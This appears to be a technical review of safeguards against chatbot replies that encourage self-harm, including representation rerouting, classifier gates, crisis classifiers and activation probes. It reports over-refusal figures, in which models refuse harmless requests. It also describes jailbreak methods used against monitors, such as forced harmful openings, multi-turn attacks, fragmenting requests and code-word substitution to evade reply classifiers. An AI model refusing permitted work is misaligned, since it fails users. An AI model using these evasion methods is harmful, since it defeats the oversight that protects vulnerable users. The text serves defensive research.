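Rerouting was especially effective against harmful openings, the weakness that Qi and colleagues had traced to refusal training. It was less effective when another model kept rewording the request, and the rerouted Mistral still complied with nearly a quarter of those requests. Rerouting still compared well with adversarial training, which trains a model against a specific attack. An adversarially trained Mistral complied 31.7% of the time on average and scored only 6.00 for conversation.

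The method's main drawback was an increase in false refusals. Zou and colleagues measured these on 500 harmless requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, and counted incoherent replies as refusals. For Llama-3, the number rose from 11 (2.2%) to 31 (6.2%). The new rate is still far below the 20.6% they measured for Claude 3 Opus, but the increase would mean 40,000 more failures in a million such requests.

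The method also worked beyond text chat. When the researchers forced a Llama-3 agent to begin its reply with a call to a software tool, it carried out 14% of harmful requests after rerouting, down from 82%. A model that accepts images complied with 14.3% of harmful requests accompanied by manipulated pictures, down from 91.0%.

### How far protection spreads to other harms

Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each and tested every model on all six. For Llama-3, protection was strongest in the category a model had trained on, and in other categories it depended largely on how similar the harm was to that category. Training on a broad category such as harmful and illegal activities carried over better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. Mistral's protection held up comparatively well across categories.

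A developer who wants to stop replies that encourage self-harm therefore can't assume that examples about fraud or hacking will be enough. Suitable examples are also difficult to write. Zou and colleagues targeted content that a model should never produce, but a reply that names shops selling a household item is harmful only if the user has shown signs of suicidal intent.

The rerouting loss applies to the user's words as well as the reply, which creates a further risk. If a developer paired messages of despair with replies that encourage self-harm and put them in the circuit breaker set, training would reroute the activations for the messages too, and the model might break down as soon as someone confided in it. Putting the same messages in the retain set with supportive replies might prevent this, but Zou and colleagues did not test such a mixture. Removing the user's message from the harmful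 examples would avoid the problem, but it would also remove the context that makes some of the replies harmful.

### Rerouting compared with halting the reply

Zou and colleagues also tested a simpler design that leaves the model unchanged. They trained "harmfulness probes" to tell the activations in the two data sets apart, and ran them on every token of the reply. If any token scored above a threshold, the software stopped the reply and replaced it with a refusal. For a fair comparison, they set the threshold so that the probes caused about as many false refusals as rerouting.

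| Harmful compliance, average of five tests | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| With a linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| With a small neural network as probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| With rerouting | 3.1% | 11.2% |

Rerouting had the best averages, although the neural network probe beat it in two of the five tests on Mistral. The comparison probably overstates how well the probes work, because the attackers didn't know about them. Zou and colleagues note that attacks designed to fool a probe can often succeed.

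For conversations about self-harm, however, the probe has a practical advantage that compliance rates don't measure. Once it stops the reply, the developer can choose what the user sees instead, such as a supportive message written with clinicians. Rerouting alone doesn't give the developer this choice. Zou and colleagues suggest combining the two, because a rerouted model's activations change so visibly when it breaks that a probe could detect the break, stop the reply and show an explanation.

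### When the reply is gibberish

Nonsense is an acceptable answer to someone who wants instructions for a weapon, but someone in distress may take it as a malfunction or as indifference. It also falls well short of OpenAI's rule that the model should never quit a conversation about mental health. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the rerouted Llama-3 answers a self-harm request with nonsense text. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that the tendency to produce gibberish greatly limits the method's usefulness wherever users need a clear and prompt refusal.

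Gibberish also complicates the measurements. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes a model that repeated a single token when its activations were altered by a different method. Software that identifies refusals by matching text may count such output as a refusal when the model has actually failed. A low compliance rate means that the model gave little harmful help, but it doesn't measure whether the user received a usable answer.

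The same rates can also exaggerate the danger that remains. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* that when one strong attack succeeds against a rerouted model, the reply often starts to stutter later on and is mostly unusable. This is reassuring for technical instructions, which are of little use if they break off halfway, but much less so for encouragement to self-harm, because two fluent sentences at the start could cause harm.

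Zou and colleagues used a single request and reply in all of their conversation tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the protection was much weaker in conversations with several turns.

### What later researchers found

*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) retested the rerouted Llama-3 that Zou and colleagues had released. Eight attacks succeeded an average of 8.0% of the time, compared with 34.0% against the original model, which broadly confirms that the method works. However, over-refusal looked much worse than in 2024, with the share of harmless but attack-like prompts that the model answered falling from 92.0% to 52.4%.

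The share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered hardly changed. But XSTest was in the retain set, so this result is weak evidence of how the model treats harmless requests it hasn't seen.

Yousefpour and colleagues then trained their own rerouted Llama-3 on different data. It gave similar protection, with an average attack success rate of 8.6%, and still answered 89.2% of the harmless prompts. The released model's heavy over-refusal therefore probably came more from its training examples and settings than from the rerouting loss.

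Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, got a less favourable result when they added harmful multi-turn conversations to the training data. The success rate of one multi-turn attack on Llama-3-8B fell from 58.5% to 16.5%, but over-refusal rose on all four tests, and on OR-Bench it rose from 8% to 36%. They found that the activations for some harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as a question about the health effects of an illegal drug, lay close to those for harmful requests, so training disrupted both.

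Their remedy was a third loss, which pushes the activations for refusals to harmful requests away from those for harmless answers on sensitive subjects:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \text{ReLU}\left(\cos(h_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{refusal}}),\, h_{\text{orig}}(x_{\text{borderline}}))\right)$$

With this addition, over-refusal on OR-Bench returned to 8%, and the attack still succeeded 16.5% of the time. On another test, over-refusal fell from 52.0% to 28.7%, still about twice the original model's 13.7%. A similar loss might help a model separate encouragement of suicide from conversations about bereavement or prevention, if a developer supplied enough examples of both.

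### Successors that aim for a refusal

The rerouting loss specifies which direction the activations should move away from, but not where they should go. Zou and colleagues mentioned steering them towards a refusal, or towards the token that ends a reply, as possibilities for future work. Several later methods use some version of the refusal idea.

Yousefpour and colleagues call theirs representation bending. Its loss has four terms:

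$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\|_2 - \alpha\|v_u\|_2 - \beta S + \gamma K$$

Here $v_s$ is the change training makes to the activations for safe text, and $v_u$ is the change for unsafe text. The first two terms therefore keep safe activations in place and push unsafe ones away. $S$ measures how similar the new activations are across different unsafe prompts. Rewarding that similarity is meant to draw them towards a single refusal-like direction. $K$ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on safe text have shifted.

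On Llama-3-8B, this cut the average attack success rate to 3.1%, compared with 8.6% for the researchers' own rerouted model, and both answered 89.2% of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks. When Yousefpour and colleagues forced the model to begin a harmful reply, it still continued with random tokens. Simko and colleagues point out that $-\alpha\|v_u\|_2$ has no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling indefinitely unless the developer stops training at the right time.

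Simko and colleagues avoid this by comparing two distances. For a harmful example, their loss is

$$L_h = \max\left(0,\; d(h_{\text{new}}, c) - d(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{orig}}) + m\right)$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance, $c$ is the average of the new harmful activations and $m$ is a chosen margin. The loss reaches zero once the new activation is closer to $c$ than to its old position by at least $m$. If those distances are 0.2 and 0.9 and the margin is 0.5, the sum is −0.2, so the loss is zero and training leaves that example alone. A matching term keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from $c$.

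Gathering the harmful activations in one place is supposed to make the model give uniform replies, such as refusals or warnings, instead of detailed answers. Simko and colleagues report that their method reduced the success rate of one family of attacks on Llama-3-8B from 29% to 5%, and of another attack from 14% to zero.

Xie and colleagues train the model to write the refusal itself. During training, they remove the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ from the activations at randomly chosen layers and tokens:

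$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h$$

Training suppresses the model's refusal signal, as jailbreaks were found to do. Some training examples also start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. The model must still refuse, so it learns to do so even when its internal state has been compromised. Across four families of open models and six attacks, the method reduced attack success rates by about 95%.

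Xie and colleagues justify their method partly by saying that rerouted models remain vulnerable to harmful openings. The other evidence on Llama-3 doesn't fit this well, since Zou and colleagues and Yousefpour and colleagues both measured a success rate of only 3.3% for such attacks. The case for an intelligible refusal is stronger. The training would work the same way with a supportive reply as the target text, so a developer could try that for conversations about self-harm.

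*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) proposes a gate that opens only when a detector finds a harmful request and then steers the whole reply towards refusal. The reasoning is that later layers can compensate for a fixed change to the activations, while a gate acts on the decision to refuse.

*HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) redacts parts of a reply instead of breaking it or refusing. It leaves the original model's parameters unchanged and adds two detectors that read the model's activations. The first checks whether the text as a whole looks harmful. If it does, the second scores each new token in its context, and the software displays "redacted" in place of any token above a threshold. The model still receives the original token, so it continues writing as if nothing had been removed.

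The system scored 0.90 to 0.96 on F1, which combines the share of redactions that were correct with the share of harmful tokens caught, under a slightly relaxed standard for a correct redaction. Attacks on the modified Llama-3 succeeded 0.9% to 6.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% to 40.0% for the original model.

Redaction suits replies that are dangerous because of a few details, such as a quantity or the name of a chemical. But encouragement to self-harm often comes from the overall meaning of a passage. The metaphor about "release" in the study of delusional spirals, for example, might convey the same message even with some words removed.

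### From research models to chatbots

None of these results comes from a chatbot in public use. Zou and colleagues built a stronger model, Cygnet, by combining rerouting with other ways of controlling activations in Llama-3-8B. Cygnet complied with harmful requests 0.8% of the time on average and scored higher than the original model on general ability. Yousefpour and colleagues tested only open models and say their findings may not apply to the largest proprietary ones.

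For companies that build on open models, how well a safeguard holds up may matter more than its initial score. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used rerouting to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons in models with 6.9 billion parameters. This worked about as well as removing the relevant documents before training. Unlike models trained on the filtered data, the rerouted models also resisted answering dangerous questions when the prompt contained the answer.

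But the effect wore off quickly when O'Brien and colleagues trained the rerouted models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, while the filtered models were unaffected. A company that trained a rerouted model further to give a companion app its own personality could therefore accidentally remove the protection, so it would need to repeat the safety tests after every round of training.

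## Classifiers that read the conversation as text

A classifier gate scores text and triggers an action when the score is above a threshold. Because the gate is separate from the chatbot, a company can retrain or replace the chatbot without weakening the protection. Many recent gates are themselves language models.

### How developers build a gate

Developers begin with a written policy. According to *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced an early open classifier for chatbots, they need both a list of risk categories and guidelines on what is allowed within each one. For example, developers who list "self-harm" as a category still have to decide how to treat a bereaved parent or a novelist who raises the subject.

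*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's version of such a policy, called a constitution. It lists both harmful and harmless categories. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, classes purifying a restricted chemical as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. Without the harmless list, a classifier tends to treat the whole subject as dangerous. A constitution for self-harm would presumably need harmless categories for grief, recovery and prevention.

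*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy for mental health chatbots, written with the help of clinical psychologists. The policy sorts users' messages into safe, self-harm and harm to others. A message about "drowning in work" is safe, as is one that describes depression without suicidal thoughts. A past suicide attempt counts as a risk if the user connects it to how they feel now. Harm to others has its own category because clinicians have different duties there, such as reporting abuse.

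Developers next collect examples of messages the classifier should flag and messages it should not. Real crisis messages are rare and private, and general datasets contain few of them. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, note that only 89 of the roughly 10,200 prompts used to train Llama Guard concerned self-harm. Developers therefore often have language models write the examples.

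Sharma and colleagues used a model without safety training to write requests and replies for every category in the constitution. They made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also added ordinary harmless requests to reduce false alarms. Farinhas and colleagues generated whole conversations, in which one model played a patient and another replied as a therapist. The patient followed one of about 300 scenarios written with clinical experts. A model labelled each of the patient's messages five times, and the researchers kept the majority label. This gave them 5,812 labelled messages, 62% of them safe. Many of the safe messages, such as those containing metaphors about death, look risky.

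The developer then fine-tunes a language model to write a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", after the text. The probability that the model gives to "unsafe" serves as the score $p$. If $y$ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one, training minimises

$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

A harmful example that scores 0.9 adds about 0.11 to this loss, while one that scores 0.1 adds about 2.30, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

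The last step is to choose the threshold. Sharma and colleagues had one classifier for incoming messages and one for replies, so they tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. For example, the system could refuse at most 0.5% more of the harmless requests in a set of real multi-turn conversations than the unguarded model did.

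### The message, the reply or both

A classifier of incoming messages can act before the chatbot replies, but it can't take the reply into account. The mental health app Ash uses one to look for suicide risk. According to *Beyond Simulations* (2026), it receives only the user's text and works independently of the chatbot. A helpline banner can therefore appear alongside an ordinary, appropriate reply, for instance when the user mentions suicidal thoughts from years ago.

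A classifier that reads only the reply checks for harmful content, however the user worded the request. In July, Mila (2026), an AI research institute in Quebec, released one to detect chatbot replies that encourage or assist suicide, and it is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, an announcement by the nonprofit that distributes the classifier, reports an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples. On a smaller handwritten set of indirect and coded replies, the classifier caught about 89% of the harmful ones. It checks each reply without the surrounding conversation, and its developers have yet to establish how well it works on real chatbot replies.

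Anthropic's first system used both kinds. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier triggered.

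A replayed sample of the attackers' prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's safety training alone. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding a reply classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The 14% figure was low partly because many attackers had already softened their questions to avoid being blocked.

The prototype was too strict to deploy because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of harmless categories and recalibrated the thresholds. The new version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and used 23.7% more compute. Anthropic reports that this version cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and that participants in a bug bounty programme found one jailbreak that worked across its questions.

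Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through an innocent-looking text so that the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model replace sensitive words in its reply with harmless ones. In an example from Anthropic, the user makes "food flavorings" a code for chemical reagents, and the model's reply, read on its own, sounds like cooking advice. The reply classifier never received the part of the conversation that set up the code.

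In conversations involving self-harm, whether a reply is safe can depend on context even when the user isn't trying to trick the model, as in OpenAI's example of the household item. In one test item that Zhang and Ren print, a user expresses suicidal despair and asks for programming lessons, and the chatbot cheerfully begins the lesson. A classifier that received only the reply would have no reason to flag it.

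Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier. It first scores the user's message and then, as the model writes its reply, scores the reply so far together with the conversation that led to it. They reused an input classifier for this, without special training. In their tests, people tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

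| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | 13 in 695,000 queries | 2 in 226,000 queries |
| Failures per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find such an attack | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Refusals in real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |

The failure rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four serious failures, so the two observed could easily be luck. A later version put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. It had five serious failures in 569,000 queries and used about 28% of the original computation. Together, the two exchange systems had seven failures, compared with about 15 expected at the old rate, which is some evidence that the improvement is real. Anthropic's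 production system now uses a probe for the first check.

All of these tests concerned weapons, not self-harm, and the testers were trying to defeat the system, which a person in crisis usually isn't. The reason for reading both sides of a conversation applies at least as strongly to self-harm, because the same reply can be safe for one user and dangerous for another. But the failure rates and low refusal rates from these tests don't apply to self-harm. People are much more likely to seek comfort by talking about suicide than about nerve agents, and many harmless conversations about suicide closely resemble dangerous ones.

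### Models that receive the policy with the text

Fine-tuning builds the policy into a classifier's parameters, so changing the policy usually requires new examples and retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead takes a written policy from the developer along with the text, and reasons through the policy before giving a label. A company whose filter was blocking conversations about bereavement could rewrite a paragraph of the policy and use the new version the same day.

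The model comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with other models on an internal test and two public ones:

| | Accuracy on several policies at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
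| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the original model | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

Scores in the first column are lower than accuracy on individual policies, because an answer counts as correct only if the model gives the right label under every policy it received. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 47%. None of the three tests is specifically about self-harm.

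OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard can still be outperformed by classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples, especially on complex risks, and that it is slow and expensive to run on everything. To reduce the delay and expense of its own Safety Reasoner, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what the larger model checks, and sometimes sends the user the reply before the check finishes. A check that finishes after the reply is sent is too late if the reply encourages self-harm.

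Anthropic's results are consistent with the first limit. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they prompted in three different ways to do the same job. The trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less.

If a model reasons in writing, the developer can inspect that reasoning when a decision looks wrong. OpenAI warns, however, that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't match the policy the developer supplied.

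### Classifiers built for crisis messages

Some crisis classifiers help people respond to urgent messages sooner. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes one called CMD-1, which picks out urgent messages for a crisis team. Its developers started from a random sample of 200,000 messages that patients sent to Cerebral, a mental health company. Most chatbot developers have no comparable collection of real messages with reliable labels.

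Verily, a health technology company, built its filter by writing detailed instructions for a GPT model. The filter first decides whether a message shows a crisis, then assigns it to one or more of eight types, including suicide, self-harm, psychosis and abuse. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises, and on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from a public NVIDIA collection. Clinicians labelled or checked both sets. The researchers also tested OpenAI's and NVIDIA's general-purpose filters.

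| Filter | Test messages | Crises missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | Verily's simulated set | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Verily | NVIDIA's set | 1.8% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI | Verily's simulated set | 58.1% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI | NVIDIA's set | 11.8% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA | Verily's simulated set | 24.1% | 24.4% |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA's set | 9.3% | 11.4% |

Verily's filter missed very few crises in either set, but its false positive rate was about 18 times higher on messages from outside the company than on the simulated set. The simulated set was probably too easy. Its harmless messages were about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet, and 91% of its crisis messages stated the danger outright. Testing on it can't show whether a filter would wrongly flag messages from a grieving widow or someone asking about suicide prevention.

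The comparison is also somewhat unfair to OpenAI's filter, which has no categories for psychosis or neglect, though it still missed about a third of the messages about suicide. Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for Verily, note that every message was in English and had no surrounding conversation, and that filters tend to fail more often in longer conversations.

The MindGuard classifiers take the earlier conversation into account. To test them, Farinhas and colleagues had ten licensed psychologists play patients in conversations with a chatbot, and had three others, who could see the preceding conversation, label each message. With each classifier's threshold set to catch 95% of the risky messages, the larger, 8-billion-parameter MindGuard classifier wrongly flagged 5.4% of the safe ones. The rate was 8.8% for Llama Guard 3, 13.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, and 93.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

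Part of that last result may come from how the researchers obtained the scores. They used the probability of the word "unsafe", which is likely to be close to 0 or 1 once a model has reasoned to a decision, so moving the threshold has little effect until the classifier suddenly flags almost everything. The test also included only about 42 risky messages (3.7% of 1,134), so missing one changes the detection rate by more than two percentage points.

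Farinhas and colleagues then tested whether an alarm improves the chatbot's behaviour. A model played patients whose conversations started innocently and later revealed a crisis. When the classifier raised the alarm, the chatbot received a hidden instruction to respond to the risk. With GLM-4.6 as the chatbot, the share of conversations in which it ignored the crisis fell from 25.1% to 7.6%. Replies that engaged harmfully with the crisis fell from 13.7% to 3.3%. GLM-4.6 also played the patients, labelled the training data and graded the results, so the classifier may have learned to match that model's risk labels better than a clinician's judgement.

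A study of a self-harm detector built at IBM has the clearest evidence of how far test scores can mislead. Zhang and Ren trained the detector on 40,000 Reddit posts, half from a forum about suicide and half from one for teenagers. It was 97% accurate on other posts from the same forums. On 20,000 prompts and replies from an internal chatbot, it caught only 36% of the self-harm content, and 30% of its alarms were correct. These percentages imply that it found 32 of 89 harmful items and raised 74 false alarms.

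The researchers suspected both the wider range of subjects and the way language models write. To test the second explanation, they had a model paraphrase the Reddit posts, and the share of self-harm posts that the detector caught fell from 96% to 70%. But at least one published paraphrase leaves out whole sentences, so some of the drop may come from lost content rather than style.

To fix this, they collected the detector's false alarms from the chatbot logs, had people check them, and added them to the training data as a third, neutral category. The retrained detector caught 93% of the harmful content, and 82% of its alarms were correct. By the same arithmetic, it caught 83 of the 89 harmful items and raised 18 false alarms. The new training examples and the test came from the same chatbot's logs, so the improvement might be smaller in a different app. Still, a developer who reuses a classifier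 should expect to repeat this correction with text from their own service.

### Why most alarms are false

The first IBM detector wrongly flagged fewer than four harmless items in a thousand, yet most of its alarms were wrong, because harmful items were rarer still. The problem is worse for a general chatbot. If $\pi$ is the share of messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent (0.05% by OpenAI's estimate), $s$ the share of those messages that a detector catches and $f$ its false positive rate, then

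$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies this to a million messages, 500 of them risky, and a detector that catches 95% of the risky ones:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4%, as for MindGuard | 475 | about 54,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 475 | about 1,000 | 32% |
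| 0.0475% | 475 | 475 | 50% |

For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless message in 2,000. None of the crisis classifiers above had a false positive rate that low while catching 95% of risky messages. MindGuard's false positive rate might be much lower than 5.4% in a general chatbot, though. Harmless messages there are mostly about code, recipes and homework, which should be easier to recognize as harmless than a therapy conversation.

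The estimate of 500 is uncertain. OpenAI says its figures could change materially, since small differences in measurement have a large effect on something so rare. If the true number were 1,000, more than nine in ten alarms from the detector with a 1% false positive rate would still be false.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on the service as well as the detector. If 3.7% of the messages in a mental health app were risky, as in the conversations that Farinhas and colleagues collected, about 40% of MindGuard's alarms would be correct at the same error rates. A company that moves a crisis classifier from a specialised app to a general one, where risky messages are rarer, can expect a much lower share of correct alarms.

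A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose a slower model checks the 10,470 messages flagged at the 1% rate and confirms 95% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. About 451 true and 500 false alarms would remain, and the slower model would process only about 1% of all messages. These error rates are invented, and harmless messages that fool the first classifier are probably harder than average for the second.

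*Beyond Simulations* describes this arrangement in Ash, where a fast model flags anything that might be relevant and a language model then checks it. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) proposes a similar design. Its second model separates risks that call for action from ambiguous remarks. If it confirms a risk, the chatbot receives guidance on how to respond while maintaining rapport with the user.

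### Blocking a reply or showing a helpline

At a 1% false positive rate, a helpline banner is worth showing if the good it does for one person at risk outweighs the harm of about 21 unnecessary banners. That seems plausible, because someone who doesn't need the banner can ignore it and keep talking.

However, false alarms add up for each user. If errors were independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm at the 1% rate and about a 10% chance at 0.1%. In practice, the errors would cluster among people who often discuss grief, illness or their own recovery, and an app that cut off the conversation at each alarm would be nearly unusable for them.

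Blocking incoming messages from people who may be at risk would mostly stop acceptable replies, even if the classifier had no false positives. In OpenAI's automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of GPT-5's replies met the company's standards. If 9% of the replies to the 475 correctly flagged messages fell short, blocking all 10,470 flagged messages would stop about 43 bad replies. The real number would probably be lower, because OpenAI chose conversations that models often fail on, and a reply can fall short without encouraging self-harm.

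The block would also cut off more than 400 people who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts and were about to receive an acceptable answer. Farinhas and colleagues warn that being cut off may deepen a person's shame and make them less willing to speak up again.

A developer can avoid much of this by using a different detector for each action. A classifier of the user's messages, with a low threshold, can trigger a helpline message or a hidden instruction to the chatbot. An exchange classifier, with a much higher threshold, can stop the reply, because it flags what the chatbot has written and not how the user feels. Harmful replies are presumably even rarer than messages from people at risk, so the exchange classifier would need an extremely low false positive rate. No published test of an exchange classifier measures that rate for self-harm.

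## Probes that read the model's activations

A text classifier has to process a conversation from scratch, even though the chatbot has already processed it to reply. A probe avoids this duplication by taking the chatbot's activations as its input. Zou and colleagues' harmfulness probes worked this way in 2024, and Anthropic and Google have since built probes into their safeguards against weapons and hacking requests.

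### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in a token's activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$z = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. A score $z$ above 0 gives a probability above 0.5. Suppose an activation has only three numbers, the weights are (0.5, 1, 0.8) and $b$ is −1:

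| Activation | Calculation | Score $z$ | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 3) | 1.0 − 1.0 + 2.4 − 1 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| (2, −1, 0) | 1.0 − 1.0 + 0 − 1 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

To find the probe's weights, a developer runs labelled conversations through the chatbot, collects the activations and minimises the same kind of loss used to train a text classifier. This does not change the chatbot's parameters, so the probe affects replies only when its score triggers some action.

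A probe needs far less computation than a second language model. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the probe uses all 4,096 numbers from each of the chatbot's 46 layers. It does one multiplication and one addition per number, which comes to 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. Anthropic had earlier tested an intermediate option that retrains only the final layers of a model as a classifier and shares the rest with the chatbot.

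Only a developer with access to a model's activations can probe them directly. A company that builds a companion app on someone else's chatbot typically receives only text. It could run the conversation through a separate open model and probe that model's activations, but it would have to pay for the extra computation.

### Scoring an unfinished reply

A probe that guards a streaming reply has to produce a score after every token, and a single odd token can produce a very high one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore train the probe on the average score over the last $M$ tokens:

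$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2 each. The last token alone would give a probability of harm above 0.99, but the average over all 16 is −1.4, which gives about 0.20. If all 16 tokens scored 2, the probability would be 0.88, so moderate but consistent evidence counts for more than an isolated spike. A window of about 16 tokens worked best in tests, and shorter and longer windows let more attacks through. In use, the software keeps a running average that gives the most weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

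Training labels cause a further problem because they apply to a whole exchange, but the probe also has to score its beginning. Two replies might open with the same sympathetic paragraph, and only one might go on to encourage self-harm. Ordinary training penalises a low score for that paragraph in the harmful exchange and a high score for it in the harmless one. The probe minimises its total penalty by giving the paragraph a probability of 0.5, even though the paragraph is harmless both times.

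Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the positions with the highest scores:

$$L = \sum_t w_t \, \ell(y, \bar{z}_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss at one position, $y$ is the label for the exchange, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. They set $\tau$ to 1. This example has only three positions, with averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3:

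| Exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the probe correctly raises its score at the end | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless, and the probe raises a false alarm at the end | 1.03 | 3.04 |

With equal weights, the correct probe has the larger loss, because its low scores at the start count as errors. With Anthropic's weights, those scores barely affect the loss, and the false alarm adds a large penalty. A probe that never raised its score would also have a high loss, 4.02 if all three scores in the harmful exchange were −4.

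Cunningham and colleagues tested the result on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about weapons from a chatbot. They set the threshold so the probe would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, nearly matching a text classifier built from the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5. Attacks succeeded more often against probes that used fewer layers, and most often when the researchers left out both training changes.

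The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did. A self-harm probe would make a comparable error if it flagged people who are grieving or asking about prevention.

### Anthropic's production cascade

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that uses the probe as the first stage of a cascade, an arrangement in which a cheap detector passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the text, and the software combines the two scores:

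$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −4 would give −0.15, so a strongly negative classifier score can cancel a high probe score. The combination helps because the two detectors tend to make different mistakes. On the attack data, the probe and the text classifier ranked exchanges less similarly than two text classifiers did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the small text classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone.

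During a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. If every alarm from the probe had ended a reply, that threshold would have stopped far too many replies, but more than 99 in 100 escalations only used some extra computation.

The cascade uses about a fortieth of the computation needed to run the exchange classifier on everything. According to Anthropic, it would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4. It didn't produce fewer false alarms than the two systems just before it, which flagged 0.038% and 0.036% of production traffic.

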